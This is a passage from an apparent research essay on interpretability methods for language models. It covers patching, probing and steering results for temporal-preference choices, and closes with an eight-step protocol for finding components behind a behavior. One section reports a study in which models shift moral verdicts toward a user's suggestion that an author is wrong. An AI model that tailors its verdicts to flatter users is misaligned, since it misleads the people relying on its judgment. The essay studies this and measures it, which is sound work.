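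Attention at layer 24 was also the most important attention component in a task that involved no preference. The model had to classify goals such as cooking dinner for the family or becoming a top chef as short-term or long-term. The researchers leave open whether the layer represents time horizons or just helps the model choose between two answers. Patching the same layer on two-option questions unrelated to time would help distinguish these explanations.

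Linear probes could tell short-term from long-term options with 99.2% accuracy at layer 26. When the researchers shuffled the labels, accuracy fell to about 50% at every layer, so the probes had not just memorized noise. But accuracy was already about 80% at layer 0, before the model had done much processing, which suggests that much of the difference was detectable from the wording of the options. Probes could also decode an unrelated property, the reliability of a chain of reasoning, with over 95% accuracy in layers 19–31. Successful probing is therefore weak evidence about the function of these layers.

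Steering worked best at layers 19–22, earlier than both the best layer for probing and the most important layer in patching. At layer 22, steering multiplied the odds of choosing the long-term option by about 3.4 on 20 held-out questions. It also shifted answers to open-ended prompts from immediate problems toward longer-term strategy. Slightly stronger steering degraded the generated text.

In its ordinary choices, the model still picked the long-term investment 47–53% of the time when a deadline of one to five years ruled it out, largely because of the order of the options. A component that affects this choice may therefore track an option's position as well as its delay.

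The paper emphasizes that four of its methods converge on layers 17–35. Those are 19 of the model's 36 layers, so agreement on the region is weak evidence. The four methods other than probing all selected attention at layer 24, which is stronger evidence. Together, the results make a good case that this layer affects choices involving time in this model, but a weaker case that its effect is specific to temporal preference.

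### A clear effect that explains little

A component can affect a behavior much more than random components do and still account for only a small part of it. Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, studied what happens when a user describes a moral conflict and suggests that its author is in the wrong. They ran the same response with and without the suggestion and used KL divergence to compare the next-token probabilities at every position, so their target included every change in wording, not just the final verdict.

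To find important tokens, researchers trained a small module to edit the activations at one middle layer and imitate the effect of adding or removing the suggestion. They then used integrated gradients to score the edit at each token. The scores predicted the effect of deleting single edits, with a median correlation of 0.58 in Gemma-4-E4B-it and 0.68 in a DeepSeek model. Edit size was a weaker predictor (0.36 and 0.53), so the scores reflected more than size.

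High scores were common on the final question and on filler tokens such as indents and line breaks. These scores described only the trained module, so the researchers tested the same places in the original models by patching in activations from the other prompt. Patching the filler tokens removed 11.4% of the difference in Gemma, and patching the question removed 11.3% in the DeepSeek model. Patching both removed 16.2% in Gemma and 19.3% in the DeepSeek model.

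Patching these tokens had about 2.3 to 8.1 times the effect of patching the same number of random tokens. Im and colleagues describe the patched tokens as carrying a substantial part of the suggestion's influence, but more than 80% of the difference remained after patching. One likely reason is that they patched only one layer, so information about the suggestion could still reach later layers from other tokens. The patched tokens contribute to the effect, but the experiment does not identify its main cause.

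### A short protocol

For a set of preference pairs, a researcher could proceed as follows:

1. Define the behavior in terms that a judge can apply to new text. Sample some responses and check that the margin tends to be higher on prompts where the behavior is more common.
2. Set aside about a third of the prompts for testing, and keep all paraphrases of a prompt in the same group. Balance the pairs for length and style where possible.
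3. Rank the components with a gradient method. Exactly patch the top 50 and a random sample of the others.
4. Build a small set by greedy patching. Choosing 10 components from 50 candidates takes 455 patched evaluations per pair. Repeat the search with other wordings, and test each set on the other's prompts.
5. On the prompts set aside for testing, remove the set and then keep only the set. If removal does little, hold the later components fixed to look for backups. Report the share of the full effect in each case.
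6. Repeat these tests with 100 random sets, matched for component type, layer and size of activation change.
7. Sample several responses to each test prompt with and without the intervention. Have a judge who doesn't know which is which grade the behavior and the quality of the text separately. If only the margin changes, go back to the pairs and look for a confound.
8. Run the same intervention on a task with the same format but without the behavior, such as criticizing a poem when the user gives no opinion, and on an unrelated ability such as math. If these change as much as the behavior does, describe the components as general ones.
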